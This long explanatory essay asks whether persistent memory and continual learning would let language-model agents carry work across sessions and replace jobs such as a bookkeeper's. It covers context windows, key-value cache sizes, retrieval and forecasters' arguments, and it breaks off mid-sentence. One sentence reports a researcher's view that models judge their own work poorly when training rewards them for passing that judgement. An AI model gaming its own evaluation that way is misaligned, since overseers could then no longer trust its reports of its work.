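# Persistent memory in large language models: would it let them carry work across time and take over jobs, and what do the forecasts rest on?

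## What persistent memory is, and three claims made for it

Persistent memory, in a system built on a large language model, is any information the system keeps from one session and can use in a later one, wherever it is stored. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. The model has no persistent memory on its own, so developers have to add it.

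The lack of persistent memory matters because a person who forgot everything each evening could not hold most jobs. Many forecasters think that lasting memory, or learning on the job, is what separates today's systems from ones that could run a project for weeks or take over a job. Others think the gap is smaller, or that the main thing missing is something else.

### Why each session starts from nothing

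Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine what text it produces for a given input. The weights store what the model learned about the world, and they normally stay fixed after release. Correcting a mistake in conversation does not change them, however many people do it. A company may train a later version on some of these conversations, but this is not automatic. OpenAI's developer documentation says the company does not train on data sent through its programming interface unless the customer explicitly consents.

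The model's other source of information is its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Developers measure the window in tokens, or word pieces. *Context windows*, a technical documentation page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, compares the window to working memory, as distinct from the text the model trained on. A model can adapt a good deal to the text in its window, an ability researchers call in-context learning. For example, a model given three invoices with the right account codes will probably code a fourth the same way, though its weights have not changed. It loses this adaptation when the session ends and the text is gone.

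A language model retains nothing from one message to the next, even within the same conversation. OpenAI describes each request for text as "independent and stateless". To continue a conversation, the software resends the whole exchange with every new message, and the model processes it again from the beginning. OpenAI can also store the transcript on its own servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it, but it still bills all the earlier tokens as input.

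Anthropic's current models have context windows of up to a million tokens, compared with 200,000 for its older ones. Anthropic's lesson for ordinary users, *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, puts a million tokens at about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. A single request to one of the larger models can include 600 images or PDF pages. But Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills up, and a bigger window only helps while the session lasts. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes the company as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

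### Where lasting information can sit

Developers get work out of a model by putting it in a harness, which is software that runs the model's tools, builds its context and stores its notes. When a model in a harness takes actions towards a goal over many steps, it is called an agent. Information from an agent's earlier work could survive in any of five places.

- The weights, if someone trains the model further on records of its use.
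- The context window, for as long as the session stays open or the harness passes a summary of it to the next one.
- External memory, meaning notes, files, skills (written procedures) or databases that sit outside the weights until the harness reads them back into the context.
- The code of the harness, which a developer or the agent itself can rewrite, for instance to run a certain check before every payment.
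- The agent's tools, such as a script it once wrote to import one bank's odd file format.

Where the memory is kept makes a practical difference. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, starts every session with a fresh context window. It carries knowledge between sessions in files of instructions written by the user and files of notes that the agent writes for itself from the user's corrections. Anthropic says these files guide the model but don't force it to comply. If two instructions conflict, the model may follow either one. To block an action regardless of what the model decides, users have to set up a rule that the harness enforces.

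Locks can outlive their purpose. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* observes that harnesses encode assumptions about what a model cannot do on its own, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. One example is a routine for resetting the context, which Anthropic's engineers added because an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to end tasks too soon as it neared the limit of its context window.

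Researchers often use a coarser division, between memory internal to the model and memory external to it. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 218 papers from 2023 to 2025 this way. Its internal category includes both the weights and the temporary states that a model computes while it runs, so internal memory does not always last.

One formula covers all of these places. It comes from *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which presents a test of whether agents improve with experience across a series of professional assignments:

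(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights and s for whatever the system retains outside them. The experience e is the record of what the agent did, what came back, and any feedback it got. U is the rule that turns all this into the next state of the system, and n counts the updates. (The paper also gives U a subscript n, since the rule itself can change over time.)

Suppose an agent adds a line to its notes file. The weights stay as they were, and only the second term moves:

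U(θ, s, e) = (θ, s′)

Suppose instead that a company retrains the model on last month's work and leaves the notes alone. Now only the first term moves:

U(θ, s, e) = (θ′, s)

A system could do both, but in all 17 set-ups the paper tests, the weights are frozen and all the learning has to happen in s.

The formula doesn't guarantee that an update is good. An agent that writes down a wrong rule has still changed s. The formula also leaves out the agent's environment. *Continual Learning Exam* counts a record in a business application as part of the environment, and counts a summary of that record as part of s only once the harness has pulled the summary into the model's context. This distinction affects how much memory an agent needs in an office, where the software already keeps most of the records.

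### One bookkeeper, three claims

A small wholesaler, for example, might have a single bookkeeper whose main recurring duty is to close the books each month. According to the accountancy practice GMA CPA, this means making sure that the company's internal records match what the bank statements show, what customers owe and what the company owes its suppliers. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) breaks the job into smaller tasks for a set of business agents: preparing entries for accruals (costs that belong to the month although no invoice has come), reviewing account balances, clearing open items by matching them against each other, and sorting out cases where the goods received and the invoice disagree.

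Suppose a haulier delivers goods for a company in February and sends its invoice in mid-March. At the end of February, the company's bookkeeper enters an estimate of the cost. When the invoice arrives, she has to cancel the estimate, or the company will record the same freight cost twice.

People who say an agent with persistent memory could do her work may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

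The most modest claim is that the system retains facts. The freight entry requires less memory than one might expect, because February's estimate is in the ledger and any agent that looks will find it. But the ledger doesn't record that this haulier always bills late, that its bills usually come in above the estimate, or that the owner wants small tools charged as an expense. A notes file can hold facts like these, though retrieving the right note at the right moment is harder than storing it.

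*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) isolates this requirement. In its simulation, a model acts as a company's finance chief and has to keep the cash balance positive. Its conversation resets every month, and only a notepad carries over. The simulation automatically shows the model its five most recent notes. The model can store many more, but it has to search for those by keyword or tag. A January note about a haulier might therefore be useless in July because the model never searched for it.

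A stronger claim is that the system has task continuity, meaning that it can carry one piece of work across sessions or days, without a person restoring its state, and finish it. The wholesaler's close might involve six hours of work spread over four days, because the bank file comes on Monday and a supplier's statement on Wednesday. An agent would need a record of which entries it has posted and which queries are still open. It would have to resume at the right point, post nothing twice, and end with accounts that balance. An agent could have every fact about the company stored and still fail at this. It could also succeed without persistent memory if all the papers arrived at once and the whole close fitted into one context window.

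Errors also matter more here, because a wrong balance becomes the starting point for the following month, while a forgotten preference is only an annoyance. GMA CPA notes that small errors can compound. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* reported on a 2025 test in which Penrose Labs, a research group in New York, tried models on a real company's books. The strongest models typically came within 1 per cent of the accountants' balances after the first month. One good month proves little, however, and in the first month the agent has no earlier work of its own to remember or get wrong.

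Forecasters usually track progress on long work by the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would work on it. The measure is useful, but it counts only working time. It treats the wholesaler's close as a six-hour task and leaves out the four days of waiting and resuming the work.

The strongest claim is role replacement, which means the system can take over the whole job, including duties that change and responsibility for the result. Over a year the tax rules might change, the company might open a second warehouse, and an auditor might ask why someone wrote off a debt in May. The bookkeeper gets quicker at the close over the months, and the owner gradually stops checking her work. To replace her, an agent would have to improve in something like the same way and notice when the job had changed. Somebody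 would also have to answer for its mistakes, which is as much a legal and management question as a software one.

Product language blurs these differences. The agents in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* come under the heading "Financial Close Operator", which sounds like a job title. The paper defines such headings as categories that group related capabilities for the user. Such a category describes a bundle of tasks, which may or may not add up to a job.

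### What counts as continual learning

The bookkeeper's gradual improvement is what most people mean by learning on the job. The technical term is continual learning. A workable definition is that the agent undergoes lasting updates while it is in use, learns useful things from them efficiently, and loses little of what it could do before. When new training overwrites the weights that held an old ability, the loss is called catastrophic forgetting. The updates can be to any of the five places above, so the definition does not require changing the weights.

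Whether an agent gets lasting updates at all is close to a yes-or-no question, and by that test continual learning already exists, since an agent can write a note about the haulier and read it next month. Efficiency is a matter of degree. A good bookkeeper may change her habits for good after one duplicate entry, and an agent that needs fifty corrections to do the same is still learning, but badly. Forgetting also comes in degrees, in people as much as in machines. What counts as "lasting" depends on the work. Memory that survives for four days is enough to finish closing the books, and a context window that could really keep a six-month project in view would count as lasting for that project, even if the company wiped it afterwards.

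For these reasons, asking whether a system "has" continual learning is not very informative. *Continual Learning Exam* instead sets out five cumulative tiers, based on how much of its own learning an agent manages. On the first tier, fixed rules determine what the agent keeps and when it updates. On the second, the agent makes those decisions as it works, within a familiar family of tasks. On the third, it does the same in unfamiliar fields. On the fourth, it designs its own research on a problem that someone else has set, and on the fifth, it also chooses the problems. The paper places current products such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex on the first tier, with some signs of the second.

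The paper also uses a stricter standard than ordinary usage for what memory proves. Stored state lets an agent continue a workflow, but does not by itself show that the agent is getting better at anything. An agent could complete twelve monthly closes in a row by relying on excellent notes and be no more capable in December than in January, though that might be enough for some employers.

### Where the views part

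There are three main views on what persistent memory means for work. Some argue that models cannot replace workers until they learn on the job roughly as the bookkeeper does, and that a file of notes is a poor substitute. Others argue that notes, retrieval (searching a store and putting what is relevant into the context) and long context windows will be enough, perhaps with better engineering. A third group doubts that memory is the main obstacle, and so expects solving it to change less than the other two groups do.

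Much of the disagreement is about questions that people can test. Can a model's weights keep learning after release without damaging what it already knows? Does stored experience make an agent better at later work, or does it only save time? Can people leave an agent with good memory to work on a task unsupervised for days? The remaining question is whether a system that does all of a bookkeeper's tasks has taken her job. This is harder to test because it depends on what employers want from the people they hire.

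## The case that models cannot replace workers until they learn on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, is the best-known advocate of this view. Patel (2025) called continual learning "a huge bottleneck" in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled meaning, but Patel later defined it as AI that could completely automate about 95 per cent of knowledge-work jobs.

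Patel's evidence came mostly from his own work. By June 2025 he had probably spent more than a hundred hours building small tools with language models for his production work. He wanted the models to make automatic transcripts read well, pick out clips worth posting, and sometimes draft essays with him passage by passage. These are short tasks with text as input and output, so language models should be good at them. Patel rated the models five out of ten, which he thought was impressive, but he still paid people to do the work.

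The models' work stayed at five out of ten. A human editor who picks a dull clip can find out that it was dull, work out why, and pick a better one next week. Patel's editors also noticed many small things that nobody had told them, such as what the audience responds to and what kind of material excites him. With a model, he could only adjust the prompt, and that never produced close to the same improvement.

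### Why a better prompt is not six months of correction

Patel compares prompting to an absurd way of teaching the saxophone. A student tries the instrument, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play. Nobody plays well on a first attempt, however good the notes become, because people learn to play by blowing, listening and adjusting.

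Some of what a worker learns is hard to put into words, and whoever writes the prompt has to know the lesson already. If the owner of the wholesaler has never noticed that one haulier's bills come in above the estimate, she can't put it in the instructions, whereas her bookkeeper would spot it after a few months. A model that writes its own notes might not need the owner to know the lesson, but it would still have trouble writing down what is hard to put into words.

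Patel's examples from writing and programming are better evidence than the saxophone example, because playing the saxophone is a physical skill, while much office knowledge can be put into words. When he drafted an essay with a model, its first few paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote them and showed it the result. Its suggestions then became good, but when the session ended the model lost everything it had picked up about his style. Claude Code can summarise a long session and continue from the summary, but Patel found that it would often undo an optimisation he had worked hard on with it, because the summary left out the reason for the change. These are one user's anecdotes from mid-2025, but the failure is easy to understand, since whoever writes a summary has to guess which details will matter later.

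Patel used this argument to dispute a claim by Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic. Bricken had told him that even if AI progress stalled, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. Patel thought that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stalled, because models would do many of the subtasks but a firm couldn't use them as employees.

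Patel was far more excited about what would happen once models could learn on the job. Most of what a person learns at work stays with that person, but copies of a model could pool what they learn, so one system would in effect be learning every job in the economy at once. He thought such a system might soon amount to a superintelligence, even without further advances in its algorithms. By December he had come to expect diminishing returns. The first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and the millionth might learn almost nothing new.

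### What the training budgets show

Patel's second argument is based on what AI companies spend money on. Much of their training now uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. A supply chain of firms builds environments where models practice skills such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. People don't have to rehearse every piece of software they might use, and Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that such practice makes little sense if human-like learners are close. Either models will soon pick up these skills on the job, which makes the practice pointless, or they won't, which means AGI is not imminent.

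One reply is that the companies only need to train an automated AI researcher, which will then figure out how to build a better learner. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that researchers have worked on for most of a century. He also points out that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides.

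The more serious reply is about cost. Let C be the cost of training a skill into the model once, N the number of customers who will use it, and c the cost to each customer of teaching it on the job. Training in advance is cheaper whenever

C / N < c

Suppose it costs $5 million to train a model to use a popular accounting package, and 100,000 companies then use the model, so the training costs $50 per company. A model that learned the package on the job might easily cost each company more than that in staff time spent correcting it. A sensible laboratory would therefore train the skill in advance, even if its models were excellent learners.

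Patel accepts this for common tools, but he argues that most jobs depend heavily on skills for which N is tiny. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and they could easily train for it. But the training would have to suit the way her laboratory prepares its slides, and somebody would then have to train the model separately for each of her other small tasks. Likewise, nobody will spend millions teaching a model about the wholesaler's late-billing haulier.

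This is a good argument that local learning is valuable, but if it is right, the spending no longer supports most of what it was supposed to prove. Laboratories buy environments for browsers and spreadsheets, where N is large, and they would do so whether learning on the job was two years away or twenty. The purchases suggest only that the laboratories expect to earn their money back before such learning makes the training obsolete. If an environment pays for itself within a year, they need only expect the training to stay useful for that year.

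The spending has other possible explanations. When Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, put the argument to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in February 2026, Amodei said that his company wanted enough variety for the model to generalise to tasks it had never practised, and was not trying to cover every skill. The same thing had happened with text when OpenAI moved from training GPT-1 on a narrow collection of writing to training GPT-2 on a broad sample of the internet. Someone could test this claim by training a model on a hundred office tools and trying it on another. Amodei said that training on tasks with checkable answers was already helping substantially on tasks without them, but he didn't put a number on it, and he has an obvious interest in the answer. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, suspects that researchers design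 environments partly to make a new model's benchmark scores look good at release.

### The worker with amnesia

*LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, a 2025 essay, makes the case for memory by comparing a model without it to an office worker with dense anterograde amnesia, who keeps her old knowledge and skills but can't form new memories. She could do simple tasks by following written instructions, but even data entry goes better once a person has learned the common errors and odd cases. A colleague can tell an ordinary worker once to check that two fields aren't reversed, but would have to add that warning, and every other one, to this worker's instructions. On a long project, she would also have trouble keeping track of which parts she had finished and which depended on others.

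Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* and Aubakirova and Bornstein's *Why We Need Continual Learning* (2026) both compare language models to the main character of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

The patient's case is thin evidence about employment. The condition is so rare that two patients accounted for most of the clinical literature, according to the 2025 essay, which itself presents the case as an "intuition pump". A model also has an advantage at work that the patient lacks, because it can read hundreds of pages of notes far faster than she can.

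A reader could accept the whole argument from amnesia and still expect agents to take over jobs quite soon. The essay counts summaries, retrieval and further training of the weights as forms of memory. It expects all of them to improve alongside other abilities, because the economic reward is large and crude versions already exist. It attributes agents' limitations at the time mainly to general incompetence.

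*A Definition of AGI*, published by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in October 2025, found the same deficit when it scored models on a range of human cognitive abilities. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got zero for long-term memory storage. OpenAI released them more than two years apart, and the changes that made GPT-5 better at other things did not raise this score. However, zero is roughly what one would predict for any model whose weights stay fixed after release. The score is also weak evidence of how well the same model would do a job with a good harness and a well-kept notes file.

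### Three other diagnoses

Patel has company among prominent researchers, though they put less of the blame on memory than he does.

Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in *AGI is still a decade away* that people should think of an agent as an employee or intern, and that nobody would hire one yet. One reason he gave was that agents lack continual learning. He also said they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't handle enough kinds of input and couldn't use a computer properly.

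Karpathy suggests that a person builds up something like a context window during the day, and that during sleep the brain distils part of it into lasting changes. Language models have no equivalent stage in which they go over what happened, think it through and train the result back into their weights. He imagines a stage that would change only a small subset of the weights for each person. He also asks which part of a language model would correspond to the hippocampus. Transformer explains that this brain region stores new memories quickly and in fairly separate patterns, so that they don't overwrite old ones.

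In the same conversation Patel offered a calculation that helps to explain why models seem so much quicker to learn within a session than in training. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. For the version with 70 billion weights, at 16 bits per weight, that works out at

(70 billion × 16 bits) / 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.07 bits per token

By contrast, the model holds about 320 kilobytes of temporary state for each token in its context window, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy agreed with the general idea, calling what is in the weights a hazy recollection and what is in the context working memory. The ratio compares storage space, not learning, and much of the temporary state may be redundant, but it gives some idea of how much detail could be lost when a session ends.

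Karpathy also makes nearly the opposite complaint, that models remember too much. While he was writing nanochat, a small program for building a chatbot from scratch, coding models kept suggesting a standard component that he had deliberately replaced with his own. He blamed this on too much memory of how people usually write such code. This partly supports Patel, because the models of 2025 had Karpathy's code to work with and still fell back on patterns from training. But Karpathy proposes removing knowledge from models and keeping a "cognitive core" that is good at solving problems, which is a different project from giving them better memories.

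In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever agreed with Patel's emphasis on continual learning. He said that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and make up for it by learning as they go. He pictures a superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. In his view, releasing such a system would include a period of trial and error at work.

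Yet Sutskever's most fundamental complaint is that models generalise dramatically worse than people do. He compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Asked which would have the better career, Patel chose the second, and Sutskever said that today's models are like the first, only more so. If he is right, memory alone would help less than Patel hopes. An agent could record every correction perfectly but learn only that one freight entry was wrong, and then make the same mistake with the next supplier.

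In a January 2025 interview, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also listed long-term memory as missing from models, along with reasoning and hierarchical planning. He added that models were inconsistent and couldn't invent their own scientific hypotheses, but he still thought AGI was probably a few years away. Of the four men, only Patel treats learning on the job as what matters most.

### What the argument needs to be true

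Patel's conclusion depends on three premises, and they are not equally well supported.

The argument depends on workers' value coming largely from the context they accumulate. This has been observed in some jobs. Patel has watched his editors improve, and many managers say that a new employee was not much use for the first few months. Extending the claim to white-collar work in general is conjecture. Firms hire temporary bookkeepers who are useful in their first week, because much of the job is the same everywhere. Patel contrasts the ability to build up context with raw intelligence, but Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, notes that people often count learning quickly on the job as part of intelligence.

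Patel's argument also requires that present systems fail to accumulate this context. Using an ordinary product doesn't change the model's weights, but agents do keep notes, as Patel knows. His argument therefore depends on the narrower claim that an agent with six months of notes has not improved the way a human editor does in six months. His experience supports this for the tools of mid-2025, though he was one user with a handful of tasks.

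The remaining premise, that nothing else can substitute for learning on the job, is a conjecture and the weakest of the three. Patel spent his hundred hours mainly on prompts and work within a session. He dismissed further training because he would have needed a custom practice environment for each part of an editor's work. Greenblatt thinks that simple fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) mixed with some reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, and that companies haven't made it easy to use.

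Greenblatt also doubts that human learning is different in kind from how models learn. His best guess is that people mostly learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to reinforcement learning. He thinks models are worse than people at judging their own work, especially when training rewards them for passing that judgement, and that they learn less from each example. But he sees these as differences of degree, and thinks models are improving on both. If he is right, learning on the job could come from gradual progress on existing methods, whereas Patel sees no obvious way to fit it into current models.

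Models might also become good enough at the start that they have little need to learn on the job, just as an editor who begins at nine out of ten doesn't need to improve much. Patel's ratings have gone up. In the February 2026 interview with Amodei, he put models at perhaps seven out of ten for finding clips in a transcript. He was still hiring people for that kind of work, and he said he wouldn't hand over a whole job to a model he couldn't coach, even if it could use a computer perfectly. Amodei replied that users of coding agents seldom complain that the model hasn't spent a year at the company. Patel suggested that programming is unusual because the codebase already serves as an external memory, and few other jobs have one. Amodei took this as support for his own view that by reading the codebase into its context, a model can do what would take a new employee months of learning.

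### Whether Patel has changed his mind

Patel has not changed his mind on the main point. A review of that interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, described him as "remarkably obsessed with continual learning". In August 2026, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he repeated that AI could not perform whole jobs as competently as people if all it could do was write text files from one session to the next. He also reused his saxophone analogy, this time with an infinite queue of students leaving notes for each other.

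Patel has changed his view of what happens afterwards. In December 2025 he expected that the first company to make progress on continual learning would not gain a runaway advantage, because rivals would soon copy it. By August he was predicting that the leader's advantage would compound, since the best model would attract the most work and learn the most from it. Customers would also find it hard to leave, because switching to another company's model would be like firing an employee who had spent months getting to know the business.

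Patel also acknowledged a practical problem with the pooling that had excited him in 2025. Merging thousands of separately updated copies of the weights into a single model may be harder than updating one customer's copy. He expects researchers to solve that "in due time". In June 2025 he estimated even odds that models would learn on the job by 2032, and the August essay gives no new date.

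## The case that notes, retrieval and long context are enough

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, answered Patel in August 2025. He agreed that systems built on language models won't learn the way people do, but he thought they would obviously keep learning. He argued that reasoning models had become much better at using context and that developers would soon give them far more of it. He expected the results to look "indistinguishable from continual learning".

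If Lambert is right, a model's weights can stay fixed between releases. Commercial products already include the main parts of such a system, so the disagreement is about how well those parts can work.

### How a lesson gets from March to April

Suppose the wholesaler gives its March close to an agent. Before the agent starts, the harness loads an instruction file into the context, with standing facts such as the owner's preference for expensing small tools. It also loads a list of skills, with only each skill's name and a line about when to use it. This saves space, because the full procedure for a skill such as matching the ledger to the bank statement might run to several pages and include a script. The model opens the full procedure when it needs it.

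The agent then opens the bank file, searches the ledger and posts entries. Everything it reads and does goes into the context, which might be nearly full after a few hours. At that point the harness has the model summarise what it has done and what is left to do, and starts a fresh context with the summary at the top. Developers call this compaction.

At the end of the close, the agent writes down what it learned. It puts a short note that the haulier bills two weeks late in a notes file that the harness loads every time. It saves a longer account of a dispute over damaged goods in a separate document on disk, and adds one line to the notes file with the document's location.

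In April a new session starts with the same model, the instruction file and the notes. When another damaged delivery comes up, the agent searches the documents, finds the account from March and adds it to its context.

Daniel Paleka, an AI researcher, recommends that developers use a long context, put all useful feedback into the instruction file, and turn any section that gets long into a skill. He sees no need for fine-tuning.

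Ordinary users already have some of these features. ChatGPT and Claude both write memories about a user and load them into later conversations. Anthropic added skills and compaction to Claude's free plan in February 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his AI newsletter (*AI 155 Welcome to Recursive Self Improvement*). Claude Tag, which works in the office messaging program Slack, takes instructions from a whole team.

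The newsletter Pathways AI complains that Claude's memory routinely brings up irrelevant facts, so that an answer about fruit flies might end with a remark about the user's job search. Writing a useful note is also hard, because the model has to identify what information a fresh copy of itself would lack and predict how that copy will use the note.

### Finding the right note

Harnesses mainly find stored notes in two ways.

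In similarity search, a separate model turns each stored passage into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Passages about similar things get similar vectors. The same model turns the agent's request into a vector too, and the harness loads the passages that score highest against it. A common score is cosine similarity:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the vector for the request and d is the vector for a passage. The score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when the request and the passage have little in common.

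This search is fast even over a huge store, but a passage on the same subject may not be the useful one. A search about March's freight estimate will find notes on freight, but it could easily miss a note that the company changed its policy on all estimates in January, if that note never mentions freight. If the store holds both an old rule and its replacement, the two will probably score about the same.

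Alternatively, the agent can do the searching itself. The model picks search terms, lists folders, opens files and tries again if it finds nothing. It can go from an invoice to the supplier's file to an email about new rates, which no single similarity search would do. Agent-run search is slower, and every dead end uses up context. It also fails when nothing prompts the model to search, which was the danger with the notepad in the simulated finance job.

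### Why the context cannot simply grow

An agent with a large enough context window could keep everything in context and would never have to summarise or search. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Amodei said that longer contexts were an engineering problem rather than a research one. A company has to train its model on longer texts and then have enough memory to store the key-value cache when customers use the model.

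The key-value cache is a store of intermediate results. At every layer of the model, each token in the context gets a key and a value, both of which are lists of numbers. To produce the next token, the model computes a further list, called a query, and compares it with all the earlier keys. It then takes a weighted average of the values, with the most weight on those whose keys match best. Bonnet, Lohoff and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember, Learn, and Forget in Attention-Based Models*, write the operation as

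y = V softmax(Kᵀq)

where K and V hold all the keys and values so far, q is the query, and softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. The keys and values of old text stay the same as new text arrives, so the software keeps them in memory and saves the model from computing them again for every token.

Take a model with 80 layers and 8 key-value heads (parallel copies of this operation) in each layer. Each key and each value has 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes. The cache for one token is then

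2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes ≈ 0.33 MB

where the first 2 is there because every token has both a key and a value. These are the dimensions of the Llama 3 model in Patel's calculation, and they give the same 320 kilobytes per token.

A model with 70 billion weights would need a cache of about 330 GB to hold a million tokens of context. The weights take up 140 GB, so the cache outgrows them at roughly 430,000 tokens. *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (O'Neill and Partridge, 2026) treats this growth as a basic consequence of how such models remember, which engineering cannot remove. O'Neill and Partridge work for Baseten, which runs AI models for other businesses.

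Suppose an agent gets through 200,000 tokens a day for 250 working days, or 50 million tokens in a year. Its cache would need

50 million × 327,680 bytes ≈ 16 TB

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack, which links 72 chips closely enough to work almost as one, has about 14 TB of fast memory. A year of one agent's work for one customer wouldn't fit in it, even if the model's weights took up no space.

The chips have to store the cache and also read all of it for each new token. As the text gets longer, the computation needed to first process it grows even faster than the cache. Each token has to be compared with all the tokens before it, so a context 50 times as long requires about 2,500 times as many comparisons.

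The figure of 50 million tokens is an assumption, and a smaller number might be enough. A person reads or thinks perhaps 40,000 tokens a day, which comes to 10 million tokens over the same 250 days and would take up 3.3 TB. Ten million tokens is still ten times the longest context window Anthropic sells. Patel pointed out to Amodei that context windows grew from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between GPT-3 and GPT-4 Turbo, then stayed in roughly the same range for about two years.

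### How much an agent has to keep

People don't keep a full record of their working year. NVIDIA's developer site gives the example of a student who probably can't recall the first word of their first machine learning lecture but may still benefit from what it taught. If an agent can also work from a partial record, it would need to keep much less information.

| Method | Cache for a year of 50 million tokens | What it costs |
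|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 16 TB | Memory and time |
| Store each number in half a byte | 4 TB | Some precision |
| Summarise the text to a fiftieth of its length | 0.33 TB | Whatever the summary leaves out |
| Sparse attention to 1 per cent of the cache | 16 TB stored, 0.16 TB read per token | The model may skip something relevant |
| Retrieve 50,000 tokens at a time | 16 GB | The search may miss something relevant |
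| Replace the cache with a fixed-size state | 21 MB | New entries blur old ones |

Sparse attention, in which the model reads only a selected part of the cache for each token, mainly saves time. The system still has to store the rest because the model may need a different part for the next token, though it can move some of it to slower, cheaper memory.

Retrieval saves far more because it stores ordinary text. At about four characters per token, the whole year would take up roughly 200 MB on disk. The harness then needs a cache only for the passages it loads. The methods can also be combined, so half-byte storage would cut those 16 GB to 4 GB.

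The fixed-size state is the most drastic option. In the version that Bonnet and colleagues call linear attention, the model adds each new key and value to a single grid of numbers, S, and multiplies the grid by the query to read from it:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ ⊗ kₜ and yₜ = Sₜqₜ

The grid never grows. With the dimensions above, all the grids together take about 21 MB, as much as the ordinary cache uses for 64 tokens. The trouble appears when the model asks for the value that belongs to one particular key, kᵢ. If all the keys have length 1, it gets back

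Skᵢ = vᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (kⱼ · kᵢ) vⱼ

The first term is the right answer, and the sum is interference from every other key that overlaps with kᵢ. A space of 128 dimensions has room for only 128 keys that don't overlap at all, so over a year's work the model would have to select what to discard. Bonnet and colleagues describe writing to such a state as itself a continual learning problem.

Retrieval is the obvious choice for the wholesaler, because nobody needs a year of bank statements in view at once and the ledger already contains them.

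### Why notes might be good enough

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, changed his mind on this in February 2026 after using two new coding agents. When he gave Claude Opus 4.6 a complex project, it would search his computer for earlier projects with similar problems. It might tell him, for example, that he had run into trouble on an unrelated project two months before because a dataset needed a non-obvious preparation step to work with a certain tool. The new plan used the same tool, so the agent would allow for that step. A software engineer might pick up the same lesson over weeks in a job, and Ball struggled to see why it shouldn't count as learning on the job.

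Ball is one user describing his own experience, and programming suits this kind of memory unusually well, as Patel had told Amodei, because the work leaves a written record. Still, the agent found the lesson in existing files that nobody had prepared for it, and many offices have years of email and spreadsheets that an agent could search in the same way.

In the same month, Mowshowitz argued more generally that an agent whose notes work well enough doesn't need to form new memories. He objected to calling this fake continual learning, since "if it works it's continual learning". He accepts that proper learning in the weights would be a big deal, but he expects skills and context to provide most of the benefit, partly because models improve every few months. A company that trained its own lessons into the weights would have to repeat the training for each new model or stay one model behind.

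Samuel Hammond, an economist who also writes on AI policy, went further and suggested that learning from context is already a kind of learning in the weights. The weights themselves don't change, but the key-value cache makes the model behave as if they had. The basic algebra is short. Let a be the list of numbers that a token passes to the next layer when there is no earlier context, let a′ be the list it passes on when there is, and let W be that layer's weights. Then

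Wa′ = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

For that token, adding the context has exactly the same effect as changing W by ΔW. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended a result of this kind to all positions in the text, to later parts of the model, and to a more realistic design. Earlier theories had mostly relied on toy models.

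This makes Hammond's comparison precise, but it doesn't show that context teaches a model as well as training would. The equation holds for any context, including a page of nonsense. ΔW also depends on a, so it differs for each token, and it disappears when the context is removed. Hammond expects that developers will eventually look for ways to turn the contents of the cache into small, lasting changes to the weights, but he doubts that they have much to gain while new models keep arriving so quickly.

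People may need long-term memory mainly because they can hold so little in mind at once. Someone who can think about perhaps ten things at a time has to recall everything else when it is needed. A model with a million tokens in its context may need to do this less. Amodei estimated that reading a million words would take him days or weeks, and he described in-context learning as similar to human learning on the job, only "a little weaker and a little short term". He thought in-context learning and broad training might together be enough for the very powerful systems he expects, though he said he didn't know for sure.

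Even without any search, a notes file could last a long time. Suppose an agent with a window of a million tokens needs half of it for the task in hand, which leaves 500,000 for notes. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, the space lasts

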